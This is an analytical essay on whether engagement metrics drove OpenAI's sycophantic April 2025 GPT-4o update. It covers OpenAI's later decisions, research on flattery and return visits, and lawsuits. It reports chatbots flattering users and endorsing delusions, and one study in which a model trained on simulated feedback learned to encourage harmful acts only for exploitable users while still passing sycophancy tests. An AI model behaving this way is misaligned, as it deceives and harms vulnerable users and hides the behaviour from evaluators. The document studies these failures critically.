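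In some cases, benefit and dependence are hard to separate. *Inside OpenAI's Decision to Kill the AI Model*, a Wall Street Journal article that the Greek newspaper To Vima carried in February 2026, describes Brandon Estrella, a marketer in Arizona. He said that GPT-4o talked him out of a suicide attempt one night in April 2025, and later helped him manage chronic pain and repair his relationship with his parents. He cried when he learned that OpenAI was going to withdraw the model. Counting Estrella's visits wouldn't show whether they left him better or worse off.

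Turley's defence of three-month retention also doesn't extend to HH's daily return rate, because a worse version of ChatGPT can bring more people back the next day. Suppose 1,000 people each bring ChatGPT a problem, and only those whose problem isn't solved on the first visit return the next day. If one version solves 900 of the problems and another solves 600, the next-day return rate is 10% for the better version and 40% for the worse one. Over three months, the better version would probably have the higher rate, because people whose problems it solved would come back with new ones. But praise that people keep enjoying would raise the three-month rate too.

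Even if OpenAI is right that a high return rate shows that ChatGPT is useful, return rates can be a bad guide to choosing between versions. Suppose 50 in 100 users of the old version come back the next day, nearly all of them for help with work, and 51 in 100 users of a new version do. The overall rate still mostly reflects usefulness. But an A/B test measures the difference between the versions, which is one extra user in 100, and that user may have come back only for the flattery.

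In BG2Pod's *ChatGPT* (2026), Turley said that OpenAI has automatic classifiers that sort conversations by purpose without anyone reading them, and that the company wants to know which uses a new model has made better or worse. These classifiers could also show whether the extra visits after an update were for help with spreadsheets or for reassurance. Turley didn't say whether OpenAI breaks down its return rates this way.

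On Lenny's Podcast in August 2025, he roughly estimated that a third of the improvement in retention came from work on the model itself, including better coding and writing and the Model Behavior team's work on personality. He had overseen the April update, and he evidently believed that a model's personality affects whether people return. Someone who believes that could easily read HH's higher return rate as a point in favour of its personality.

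### Why later conduct is indirect evidence

OpenAI's actions after April 2025 can't establish what it wanted in April, partly because the episode changed the company's situation. Before HH, sycophancy was a risk that some of its staff discussed. Afterwards it was a public embarrassment, and from August it was also the subject of lawsuits. A company that had put growth first in April might have become more careful, and one that had made an innocent mistake might have become more focused on growth by December because its rivals were catching up.

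From 2023, Turley had OpenAI track how often people used ChatGPT, and engineers were using user signals in training well before HH. If both practices continued after a scandal that gave the company good reason to reconsider them, they were probably well established when it chose HH. Their continuation would be evidence of the company's general priorities, but not of who said what in the meeting where it decided to release the update.

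### The rollback and GPT-5

OpenAI first risked lower return rates when it withdrew HH within days, although users in the A/B test had been more likely to come back to it. This counts against the crude theory that the company would protect engagement no matter what. But OpenAI gave up little. It had offered HH to everyone for only a few days, its most vocal users hated the model, and leaving it in place might have driven some of them away. The company also went back only as far as the March version, which To Vima describes as still sycophantic. The rollback is also compatible with the release claim, since a company can let return rates decide a launch and later withdraw the model because of public anger.

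On 4 August 2025, OpenAI said that it had changed how it used feedback and was improving its measures of long-term usefulness, "not just whether you liked the answer in the moment". It also introduced a pop-up during long sessions that asks whether this is a good time for a break and offers two buttons, "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful". These reminders may shorten some sessions, but OpenAI says it doesn't measure success by session length. By its own standard, they would hurt its results only if they also made people less likely to return.

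GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default on 7 August, is better evidence. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* (2025) described the new model as "less effusively agreeable". To reduce sycophancy, the company had built new evaluations and trained the model not to agree too much, using examples that would normally lead it to. On prompts designed to provoke sycophancy, the share of sycophantic replies fell from 14.5% to less than 6%. The rates in ordinary conversation were presumably lower. About three months after OpenAI admitted that it had no deployment test for sycophancy, Turley said that it now measured sycophancy with every release.

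OpenAI also conceded that reducing sycophancy can sometimes reduce user satisfaction. This is the clearest public statement that it would accept some loss of approval for a less flattering model. It suggests that users' immediate reactions were no longer decisive for the company, as they had been in April.

OpenAI didn't disclose how far satisfaction fell or whether the return rate changed, so it's unclear how much it gave up. It also introduced the cooler manner in a model that was much better at coding, writing and health questions, and could reasonably expect these improvements to make up for any loss of appeal. A harder test would have been to release a version of GPT-4o that was less flattering but otherwise the same, and to keep it even if fewer people came back.

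In the same announcement, OpenAI said that GPT-5 has a router, which decides whether a fast model or a slower reasoning model should answer. OpenAI said it trains the router continuously on "real signals", including how often users prefer a response and when they switch models. Switching models is a behaviour, so by August 2025 OpenAI was openly training part of ChatGPT on behavioural data. But the router doesn't determine what the chosen model says, and switching models doesn't show whether users come back the next day, so this shows only that OpenAI had no general objection to training on such data.

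### The protest over GPT-4o

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5. Platformer's *My dinner with Altman* called the reaction the largest user backlash in the company's history. People wrote on Reddit that they had lost their only friend, or that talking to GPT-5 felt like cheating. Within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers, and Altman told reporters, "I think we definitely screwed some things up in the rollout."

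OpenAI brought the model back even though, according to Turley, usage and growth were "looking great" four days after the launch. When Heath asked him why OpenAI would pay to run an old model if the metrics weren't suffering, Turley said that it wanted to serve its most devoted users as well as the average ones. He added that "very near-term, metrics-driven decisions" usually ruin a product.

By his account, OpenAI acted on complaints in August even though its numbers were good, whereas in April it had trusted good numbers over its testers' complaints. That would be an improvement in method but not necessarily a change in priorities, because both times the company gave users what they seemed to want. OpenAI may also have had a commercial reason to listen. A few thousand angry subscribers would hardly change daily usage of a product with 700 million weekly users, but each of them could cancel,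 and OpenAI restored the model only for people who paid.

The restoration is also evidence that OpenAI had not put safety ahead of popularity. Three days before launching GPT-5, OpenAI had acknowledged that GPT-4o sometimes "fell short in recognizing signs of delusion or emotional dependency". It then brought the model back, partly for users whose attachment Turley found troubling. In the same interview, he said that OpenAI would give GPT-5 more of GPT-4o's warmth. Altman thought that people with such relationships were a very small percentage of users, and offering a risky model to adults who choose it is different from making it everyone's default. But if OpenAI had wanted to end the harm as fast as possible, it would have kept GPT-4o switched off.

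Altman also said that OpenAI would watch how many people used GPT-4o in deciding when to retire it, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*. OpenAI has rarely said publicly that usage would help decide which models people could have. This use of the metric is fairly innocent, since any company would consider dropping a product that hardly anyone used.

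### The code orange of October 2025

By October, OpenAI's internal view of GPT-5's popularity was gloomier than the one Turley had given Heath. Four employees with access to the company's Slack told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that Turley had declared a "Code Orange" to all staff. He wrote that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the new version of the chatbot, which the reporters describe as safer, wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. Schechner and colleagues also report a "code orange" that month, in which executives pushed staff to speed up ChatGPT's growth.

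This is the most explicit engagement target reported from inside OpenAI. It applied to the whole product, and a company can increase daily users in many ways that don't affect how its model talks, such as attracting new people or making the service faster. Turley has said that letting people use ChatGPT without logging in was one of the most effective changes OpenAI ever made.

The target also required only a small change from each user. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time. If they used it three days a week on average (a figure assumed for illustration), about 343 million would use it on a typical day, and a 5% increase would add about 17 million. OpenAI could reach that without any new users if each existing user used ChatGPT on one extra day about every seven weeks. Better search results could produce a change that small as easily as a warmer personality could.

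Turley's diagnosis is more worrying than the target, because he linked the competitive pressure to how the chatbot came across to people. That gave anyone trying to meet the target a reason to look first at its personality. The same month, Altman announced that OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and would let ChatGPT be friendlier again. But Schechner and colleagues report that OpenAI also improved safety in October, by changing GPT-5 so that 65% fewer of its responses broke the company's rules for conversations about mental health.

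The memo is relevant to the company-goal claim, but it was written too late to be strong evidence about the April release. It shows that growth targets could reach the people responsible for ChatGPT's behaviour, but the competition that prompted it had become much fiercer over the summer, when an image generator briefly put Google's Gemini above ChatGPT in the app store. As a rough illustration, suppose one thinks it equally likely that growth targets did or didn't shape the April release. One might put the chance of a later target like this at 90% if they did, and at 70% if they didn't, because consumer companies under pressure often set such targets. Learning of the memo should then raise one's confidence in the claim from 50% to about 56%.

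### The code red of December 2025

Altman then declared a "code red" on Monday 1 December, about two weeks after Google released Gemini 3. OpenAI ranks its internal alarms by colour, and Search Engine Journal explains that red is above orange. OpenAI therefore gave its response to Google a higher priority than it had given sycophancy in the spring, when it declared only a code orange. The comparison is a little unfair, because OpenAI could fix much of the sycophancy by withdrawing one update but had no such remedy for a strong competitor.

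Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges 'Code Red' ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) confirmed through its own sources that Altman had called for a "surge" of work on ChatGPT and would delay other projects. Early reports make Altman's memo sound like routine product work. AP, relying on the Wall Street Journal, listed speed, reliability and personalisation. A week later, Schechner and colleagues quoted a more revealing passage, in which Altman wrote that the top priority was to improve the model through "better use of user signals". As an example, he wrote that OpenAI "should be at the top of things like LM arena".

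The Journal reporters took this as an instruction to train more heavily on users' feedback, the practice behind LUPO. They write that Altman believed OpenAI had dealt with the worst effects of that approach and could now enjoy its benefits, including higher daily use. Their reading is plausible, but the quoted words don't mention training, and a company could also make better use of user signals by analysing complaints more carefully. The signal in Altman's example is which of two answers people prefer, not whether they return, so the memo doesn't support the training claim in its strict sense even if the reporters' reading is right.

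It does show how much Altman still trusted users' choices. Seven months after a model that users preferred had turned out to be sycophantic, he cited a ranking based on such preferences as his example of success. Perhaps he was right that OpenAI now had enough safeguards. Its sycophancy evaluations were in place by then, and a company with a good test for flattery can use user signals more freely than one without. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how heavily it weighted those signals afterwards.

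Executives also overruled employees who wanted to delay the next model, GPT-5.2. According to Schechner and colleagues, these employees wanted more time to improve it, while executives hoped it would give the company new momentum, particularly with coding and business customers. As with the April release, the people who wanted to wait lost the argument. But the report doesn't mention safety or sycophancy as reasons for wanting a delay, or return rates as a reason for refusing one, so the episode is better evidence that OpenAI was in a hurry for commercial reasons than that it based the decision on a metric.

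Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, played down the "code red" as a common business practice, according to *OpenAI COO Brad Lightcap says 'code red' will force the company to focus* (Nolan, 2025). "It's a way of forcing company focus," he said. Nothing in the reporting contradicts this. Altman's memo postponed work on advertising, which would have brought in money sooner, to focus on making ChatGPT more appealing. This suggests the company was more worried about losing users than about immediate revenue.

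### The retirement of GPT-4o

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It explained that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, and that the newer GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 now had the warmth and the help with creative ideas that people had missed. The announcement didn't mention harm.

To Vima reports a further reason from people briefed on the decision. They said officials had told internal meetings that they were scrapping GPT-4o partly because they found its potential for harm difficult to contain and preferred to move people to safer models. The two explanations are compatible, and OpenAI had an obvious motive to leave out the second while families were suing it. Altman had already said in October that the model "was causing some users harm that they really didn't want", but promised to keep it for paying adults, at least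 for now.

If the internal explanation is true, OpenAI gave up a model that had been very good for engagement. People involved in its training said colleagues credited GPT-4o with big jumps in daily active users in 2024 and 2025. But by February 2026, most of that benefit was gone. Quiroz-Gutierrez put GPT-4o's remaining daily users at about 100,000, while the Journal estimated there could be several hundred thousand. Even if all of them had left ChatGPT for good, the loss would have been tiny compared with a 5% growth target.

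OpenAI was also partly responsible for the small number. Only people who paid at least $20 a month could use GPT-4o, and they had to select it from a submenu for every new chat. OpenAI had let usage dwindle for six months before it acted on the harm. It seems willing to accept a small loss of engagement for safety, but prefers to wait until the loss is small. A less cynical explanation is that OpenAI waited because an earlier abrupt removal had gone badly, and distressed users needed time and a tolerable replacement.

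GPT-4o wasn't fully retired in February. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* says business and education customers could use it in their own customised chatbots until 3 April. Outside developers could also still build on it. Those uses are less likely to involve a lonely person talking to the model every night, so allowing them isn't strong evidence against the safety explanation.

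### Feedback and retention in 2026

OpenAI still describes user feedback as a guide to its models' personality. In its notes on GPT-5.3 Instant, released on 3 March 2026, OpenAI said the update "directly reflects user feedback" on tone, relevance and conversational flow, and added that benchmarks don't always reveal such problems. That is true, but it also makes these problems risky to leave to users' judgement, because flattery is a matter of tone and the users who judged the tone in April 2025 liked it.

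Two weeks later the host of BG2Pod asked Turley to divide 100 points among the measures he watched, such as daily users, subscribers and retention. He said he would put all of them on long-term retention, because people still coming back after three months must be getting their problems solved. He also said that OpenAI looks at weekly users in particular, and that it could not use any single figure as its guide. Speaking of GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4, he said that the company methodically addresses the large amount of user feedback it receives, and that this "shows up in our retention as well".

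That remark connects the two kinds of measurement more directly than anything in OpenAI's postmortems. The head of ChatGPT expects a model that responds to feedback to bring more people back, and takes the increase as confirmation that the changes were good. He is probably right in most cases. But his reasoning doesn't obviously account for an update like HH, which also followed users' feedback and brought more of them back.

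In May 2025, OpenAI promised to block the launch of a model that did better on retention but worse on sycophancy. However, it hasn't published a threshold for sycophancy or said how much a return rate can count in a model's favour once the testers object, so it's unclear what the company would now do with such a model.

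## Experiments on user approval, return visits and sycophancy

Users returned to HH more often, and it also flattered them more. They may have returned because of the flattery or because of HH's improvements in science, mathematics and memory. Which explanation is more likely depends partly on how people generally react to flattery and on what a model learns from their approval. Researchers outside OpenAI have studied both questions, mostly since the episode.

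### Flattery and the intention to return

The best-known experiments are in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), first posted in October 2025 and published in *Science* the following March. In each of two experiments, about 800 people imagined themselves in a dispute where Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In a third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns.

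Participants rated the sycophantic replies 9 to 15% higher for quality and said they would be more likely to come back with similar questions. In the live chats, they rated their likelihood of coming back 0.61 points higher for the sycophantic chatbot, on a scale from 1 to 7. Cheng and colleagues also give this increase as 13%, which is the rise in the average rating, not in the number of people who came back. The researchers asked about intentions and didn't observe returns.

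Live chats with the sycophantic chatbot also left people about 25% more convinced that they had been right, and about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

In one of the imagined disputes, the researchers also varied the tone of the reply, from warm and human-like to neutral and machine-like. Tone made no significant difference to whether people intended to return, but whether the reply took their side did. Testers who focus on tone, as some of OpenAI's did, could miss what users are responding to.

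These results have two weaknesses as evidence about HH. First, Cheng and colleagues compared endorsement with disapproval, so people may have been avoiding criticism more than seeking praise. Second, the sycophantic chatbot in the live chats endorsed users about as often as leading commercial models do, but HH was sycophantic enough that people mocked it. People who like mild flattery may dislike flattery that extreme.

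In one of the five studies in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people talked about a personal situation with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, without knowing which was which. When asked which one they would most like to continue with, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one, compared with the 33.3% expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

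In another of the studies, researchers split 1,364 people between the three chatbots and a group without one. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations with it over three weeks. People with the sycophantic chatbot consistently found it more helpful, and their sense of being understood grew faster than it did with the neutral one. This counts against the suggestion that people soon tire of praise, at least over 12 conversations in three weeks. It doesn't show that they would have returned by choice, because the researchers paid them to complete the sessions. About 84% of those with a chatbot completed every session, with no significant difference between the groups.

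*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), an analysis of what users write about ChatGPT, describes people who, once they noticed the flattery, stopped conversing with it and used it only for practical tasks. A daily return rate might not show this change, because someone who no longer confides in ChatGPT but still uses it for spreadsheets every morning counts as a returning user.

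Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) found a similar preference in thumbs ratings from users of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. *Who's in Charge?* examines conversations that could distort users' beliefs or lead them to hand over personal judgements and decisions. In some, Claude had endorsed users' persecution stories with words like "CONFIRMED". Conversations with moderate or severe potential to do this had thumbs-up rates above the baseline. The comparison is observational, and people may click thumbs-up more often in personal conversations whatever the answer. But it is probably the closest public evidence on what a thumbs reward like OpenAI's would have favoured.

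### What models learn from approval

In 2023, an Anthropic team, also led by Mrinank Sharma, analysed human preference data and found that people were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs, even after allowing for truthfulness and other qualities. This suggested that training on user approval could contribute to sycophancy, but it didn't show what would happen to a model trained on users' own clicks.

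Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tried this with a small open model that already had safety training. Another model played the users and rated the answers positively or negatively, and the researchers retrained the first model on the results over several rounds. In simulated therapy conversations, it learned to encourage drug use, theft and violence when users wanted to hear that. When only 2% of the simulated users rewarded such answers, the model learned to recognise them and answered everyone else appropriately.

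In the 2% case, the model also scored no worse than before on standard sycophancy tests. HH was easier to catch because it flattered many people openly. The experiment's weakness is that the researchers designed its users to be exploitable and described them to the model in terms that revealed this.

Han and colleagues at Meta ran the corresponding experiment with real people in 2025. They A/B tested their three versions, which differed only in the weight on predicted heart clicks, with at least a million prompts for each.

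| Weight on hearts | Change in heart clicks | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Han and colleagues found that the main change was a more cheerful tone, and that heart clicks rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. Users often click a heart as they sign off, so the model also learned to say goodbye. At the highest weight given to hearts, it sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to a user typing gibberish. The study confirms that a modest reward for approval can change a chatbot's personality and make it less helpful. But the cheerfulness that Han and colleagues measured is different from endorsing bad ideas.

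Both of Meta's heart-trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline, whereas OpenAI's Model Behavior team had complained that HH was too eager to keep the conversation going. If ChatGPT's users click thumbs-up at the end of a chat, as some other chatbots' users do, the thumbs reward would have discouraged this habit, which may then have come from something else in the training, perhaps users' side-by-side choices. This is weak evidence, because hearts on Meta's chatbot and thumbs on ChatGPT may reward different things.

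### When preference training makes sycophancy worse

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out the conditions under which training of this kind increases sycophancy. Take a prompt in which the user states something false. Before the training, the model agrees with probability *p* and otherwise corrects the user. Let *g* be the average reward for agreeing minus the average reward for correcting, and let *k* measure how hard the training pushes for reward. When the push is weak, their result comes to:

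change in the rate of agreement ≈ *k* × *p*(1 − *p*) × *g*

The sign of *g* determines whether training increases or reduces agreement, so the same training can have opposite effects on different prompts. The size of the change also depends on how often the model agreed before training. With invented values of *k* = 2 and *g* = 0.2, a model that agrees half the time will agree about 10 percentage points more often after training, while one that agrees only 2% of the time will gain less than one point. Under a stronger push, averages no longer reliably predict the effect, because a few flattering answers with extremely high rewards can outweigh many ordinary ones.

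To see how often *g* is positive in practice, Shapira and colleagues took a set of questions that each contained a user's mistake, and generated 64 answers agreeing with the mistake and 64 correcting it for each question. They scored the answers with publicly available reward models. Corrections earned the higher average reward on most questions, but agreement did on roughly 30 to 40% of them. When the researchers picked the highest-scoring of several answers, sycophancy rose on the questions where agreement had earned more and fell on the others.

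They also conjecture, as Schulman had, that the bias is strongest when people judge answers to their own prompts, but they didn't test this.

### Evidence that sycophancy starts earlier

Two studies from the autumn of 2026 challenge the view that preference training is the main cause of sycophancy. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three open models whose developers had released a copy after each stage of training. On three sycophancy benchmarks, models that had only learned to imitate good answers already scored at least 92% as high as they did after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average.

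The benchmark closest to HH's behaviour measures whether a model's advice validates people too much and challenges them too little. All three models' scores rose by 27 to 35 points while they were learning to imitate example answers chosen by developers, then changed by no more than about 4 points during preference training. The example answers apparently affected the scores more than the preferences did. One model's tendency to echo users' opinions rose from 82% to 94% in a final stage of training, even though that stage rewarded verifiably correct answers rather than approval.

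Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, argue that researchers have conflated deferring to a claim in the prompt with backing down when a user objects. They tested 13 versions of models from five families on multiple-choice questions. Every pre-trained model deferred to a claim in the prompt, and deferred more if the claim came from a professor. But pre-trained models mostly kept their answers when a user simply objected, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." Every post-trained version backed down more often. Post-training includes imitation as well as training on preferences, so this result doesn't contradict Yang and colleagues.

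These findings are a good reason to doubt that user signals originally made GPT-4o sycophantic, but a weaker reason to doubt that they made HH worse than GG. Both versions started from a model that had long since learned to imitate, and by Shapira's formula, a biased reward can change a model most when the model already tends to agree. The open models also learned from fixed sets of preferences rather than from millions of people judging answers to their own questions.

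A developer can also produce sycophancy without any user signals. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), an earlier paper by Ibrahim's group, reports that warmth training made wrong answers about 8 percentage points more likely on ordinary questions and 11 points more likely when the user stated a false belief. OpenAI was trying to improve ChatGPT's personality in April, so it could have caused some of the sycophancy this way.

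Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a smaller effect when an AI judge did the scoring. They told the judge to reward values such as supportiveness and social harmony, and trained a small model on its scores. The model agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than one trained with a judge that played those values down. They had picked values likely to cause trouble, and randomly chosen ones had effects in both directions.

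The same researchers got a larger effect without any training. Across 14 models, putting a profile of the user directly before the question increased inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points. ChatGPT's memory also gives the model information about the user, and OpenAI had found that memory made the sycophancy worse in some cases. Adding a profile to a prompt only roughly imitates that feature, but the result suggests that HH's improved use of memories deserves more attention than it has received.

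### Optimising a chatbot for retention

Developers were choosing chatbot replies for engagement before GPT-4o existed. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) studied Chai, an app in which people talk to chatbot characters, mostly for entertainment. They trained a reward model on data from users' conversations and used it to reject a chatbot's less engaging draft replies. In A/B tests on groups of 10,000 new daily users, conversations became up to 70% longer, and retention rose by more than 30%.

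Chai's result shows that a company can get more return visits by selecting for engagement, even without retraining the chatbot. It also lends credibility to the "wow" bump in daily use that the Journal's source remembered. But Chai's chatbot was a small and fairly weak model, and users may have stayed because the better replies were more coherent or more fun. The gain in retention therefore isn't evidence that flattery brings people back.

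People who run such tests disagree about what to count. *Blending Is All You Need* (2024), another paper on conversational chatbots, cautions that retention may not match what developers care about and proposes time spent per visiting user instead. OpenAI has chosen retention over time spent. Han and colleagues at Meta considered next-day returns as a possible signal, but warned that very long-term signals, such as retention, can be much harder to model than clicks. In July 2025, they still listed training on retention as future work. If a team with plenty of user data hadn't yet done it, it was probably not routine elsewhere, which is modest evidence against the training claim.

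*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) offers some evidence about what keeps a conversation going. It analyses the logs of people who had sometimes exchanged tens of thousands of messages with chatbots. After a message expressing romantic interest, from either side, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long. It was more than 50% longer after the chatbot had misrepresented itself as sentient. Such messages may have held people's attention, or people who were already absorbed may have prompted them. The users were also unusual, and the study measured conversation length, not whether people came back the next day.

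People don't necessarily keep using a friendly chatbot, either. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) describes a trial in which some people used a companion chatbot and others played word games. Four weeks after the trial ended, 65 people in each group answered a follow-up survey. Only 14 of the chatbot users said they had kept using the chatbot at all, while 40 of the word-game players said they had kept playing. The numbers are small and self-reported, but these participants were reporting what they had done, whereas Cheng's were predicting what they would do.

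### Heavy use and wellbeing

In a March 2025 study by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues asked 981 people to use ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day over four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics. The study therefore provides experimental evidence on the effects of these conditions, but only correlational evidence on the effects of spending more time with the chatbot, because participants decided how long to go on. They averaged 5.3 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged almost 28.

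People assigned the engaging voice spent 6.2 minutes a day with ChatGPT, compared with 4.4 minutes for those assigned text. Among people who used it for the same amount of time, the engaging-voice group ended up slightly less lonely and less emotionally dependent on the chatbot than the text group, though that advantage faded with heavier use. People assigned personal topics were slightly lonelier but less dependent than those who chose their own. The most engaging design therefore wasn't simply the most harmful, but comparing people with equal usage leaves out any harm the engaging voice caused by increasing usage.

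The link between heavy use and worse outcomes, by contrast, is based on how much time people chose to spend with the chatbot. It held for loneliness, contact with other people and dependence on the chatbot, even after Fang and colleagues adjusted for participants' starting scores. This rules out the simplest alternative explanation, that people who were already lonely used it more. But people whose month went badly for other reasons could have turned to ChatGPT more as it went on. The study also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether using ChatGPT was better or worse than not using it.

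The three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues is more useful for the dispute over HH because they controlled how sycophantic the chatbot was. People given the sycophantic chatbot found the conversations more helpful than those given the neutral one, but were slightly less satisfied with their dealings with other people, averaging 5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale. The harm is small and may not last, but a company that recorded only the reactions to each conversation would have missed it and concluded that the sycophantic version was better.

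### Measurements of ChatGPT

Adler published his tests of ChatGPT on 8 May 2025, about a week after OpenAI withdrew HH, so they are only indirect evidence of what a sycophancy test would have found before the launch. Measuring how much HH had changed from GG would require giving both models the same prompts, and OpenAI has published no such comparison. The company's later figures on the fall in sycophantic replies compare GPT-5 with an earlier model and don't isolate the April update.

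Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models, including GPT-4o, on 2,000 Reddit posts in which other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. On average, the models endorsed the poster's behaviour in 51% of cases. Seven of the 11 were open-weight models from Meta, Mistral, Qwen and DeepSeek, so considerable sycophancy was normal across the industry, and that background level needs no explanation specific to OpenAI.

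GPT-4o, too, was sycophantic before April 2025. Ibrahim and colleagues built their chatbots on its November 2024 version. To make a neutral chatbot, they used a second step to remove validating language that remained in the answers even without an instruction to be sycophantic. This fits other signs that GPT-4o flattered users before OpenAI introduced the thumbs reward.

### Applying the results to April 2025

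The experiments make it quite plausible that HH's flattery helped it in the A/B test. But the evidence is weakest for the link that matters most for engagement metrics, between flattery and return visits. None of these studies randomly assigned people a more or less flattering chatbot and then counted how many returned of their own accord. OpenAI's A/B test may have come close, but only OpenAI has the results.

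No outside researcher had GPT-4o's reward signals and their weights, either. Even with that information, there may be no single answer to how much of HH's sycophancy came from the thumbs reward. Suppose OpenAI had trained four versions, with and without the thumbs reward and with and without the other April changes, and had measured how often each flattered people. The figures here are invented.

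| | Without the other changes | With the other changes |
|---|---|---|
| Without the thumbs reward | 5% | 7% |
| With the thumbs reward | 6% | 30% |

If adding the thumbs reward to the old recipe raised flattery by 1 percentage point, but adding it after the other changes raised it by 23, both figures would correctly describe the reward's effect. OpenAI said the changes did their damage in combination, which suggests that the real numbers might look something like this. Training the missing versions, with only some of the changes, would show how HH became so flattering, but not whether anyone chose to release it because of its return rate.

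## Lawsuits and state investigations

Families and state governments have been suing OpenAI over ChatGPT since August 2025. The lawsuits could resolve much of the dispute over HH, because pretrial discovery lets each side demand the other's documents and question its witnesses under oath. So far the complaints include some revealing chat logs, but apparently no internal record of why OpenAI released HH.

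### The private suits and Florida's

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI on 26 August 2025. Seven more suits followed in California that November. Two concern the deaths of Zane Shamblin and Joshua Enneking. Allan Brooks, a Canadian, filed another after ChatGPT convinced him that he was making historic discoveries in mathematics.

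Tech Justice Law, a legal advocacy group, filed two of the complaints from June 2026. *Kristie Carrier v. OpenAI Foundation* is about Alice Carrier, a 24-year-old web developer in Montreal who died by suicide. *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Foundation* is about a Californian with bipolar disorder who survived a suicide attempt after GPT-4o had encouraged his belief that he was Jesus Christ. On 1 June, Florida became the first US state to sue OpenAI, with *Office of the Attorney General, State of Florida v. OpenAI Global, LLC* (2026).

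A complaint sets out what the plaintiff hopes to prove, before any judge or jury has weighed the evidence.

### What the complaints allege about engagement

Carrier's lawyers allege that OpenAI designed GPT-4o to keep users "hooked and engaged". They point to its memory of past conversations, its human-like phrases such as "I'm here for you", and its sycophantic replies. OpenAI chose such features, they write, to "deepen user dependency and maximize session duration". The Lines complaint contains the same sentence word for word. (Both also have a footnote that calls Elon Musk "Elon Must".)

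Florida alleges that OpenAI makes money when ChatGPT affirms whatever users tell it, because longer conversations produce more training data, more paid subscriptions and a higher market value. Its most concrete example is Brooks. The Attorney General's Office says that ChatGPT told him he would need a paid subscription to work out his theory fully, and that he bought one immediately. This connects a delusion with revenue, but one conversation can't show that OpenAI trained the model to sell subscriptions this way.

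All three complaints focus on how long people talk to ChatGPT. But the four employees who described HH's A/B test told the Times about users returning daily, and OpenAI has said it cares less about time spent. If OpenAI proved in court that it had never tried to lengthen a conversation, it would answer much of what these plaintiffs allege about engagement, but not their claim about the release.

The focus on session length may come from earlier cases against social networks, which earn more from advertising the longer people stay. The Social Media Victims Law Center is co-counsel for both Carrier and Lines. ChatGPT had no advertisements in April 2025, so lawyers need another reason why OpenAI would want longer conversations. Florida's suggestions are at least possible, but they could all be true even if nobody looked at a return rate before releasing HH.

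The complaints also don't identify a reward signal. Carrier's lawyers write that OpenAI programmed GPT-4o to put her "preferences and engagement" ahead of her safety, which sounds like a claim that it was trained on engagement. But they infer this from GPT-4o's behaviour, particularly how quickly it stopped recommending a crisis line when she objected, and a model trained only on approval could have behaved the same way.

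### Where the allegations come from

Florida pleads from personal knowledge only about the defendants' public statements. It pleads everything else "upon information and belief", a standard legal phrase for something a party believes but hasn't witnessed. Plaintiffs often have to rely on it before discovery. The phrase covers Florida's allegations about why OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable, and its statement that Altman has personally chosen which ChatGPT features go into production. If true, that statement would help establish who approved HH, but Florida gives no source for it.

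Carrier's lawyers base the engagement allegations mainly on her chat logs and OpenAI's postmortem of 29 April 2025. They write that OpenAI "knew exactly what it was doing", then quote its statement that it "did not fully account for" how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. But OpenAI was admitting an oversight there, which is slight evidence that it did not plan the effect.

Florida and Lines's lawyers quote the postmortem too, for its statement that GPT-4o's answers had become "overly supportive but disingenuous". OpenAI wrote this about the April update, but Florida applies it to the model that Raine used, and Lines's lawyers apply it to conversations from before his suicide attempt in March. The update couldn't have harmed Raine or Lines, because OpenAI hadn't released it yet.

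Surprisingly, neither Carrier's lawyers nor Florida cites the best public evidence for their case in their statements of fact, namely the Times's account of HH's return rate and the Journal's account of LUPO. Both articles had been out for about six months. Florida does cite an earlier Times article by Hill, published in June 2025, about people whom ChatGPT had led into delusions.

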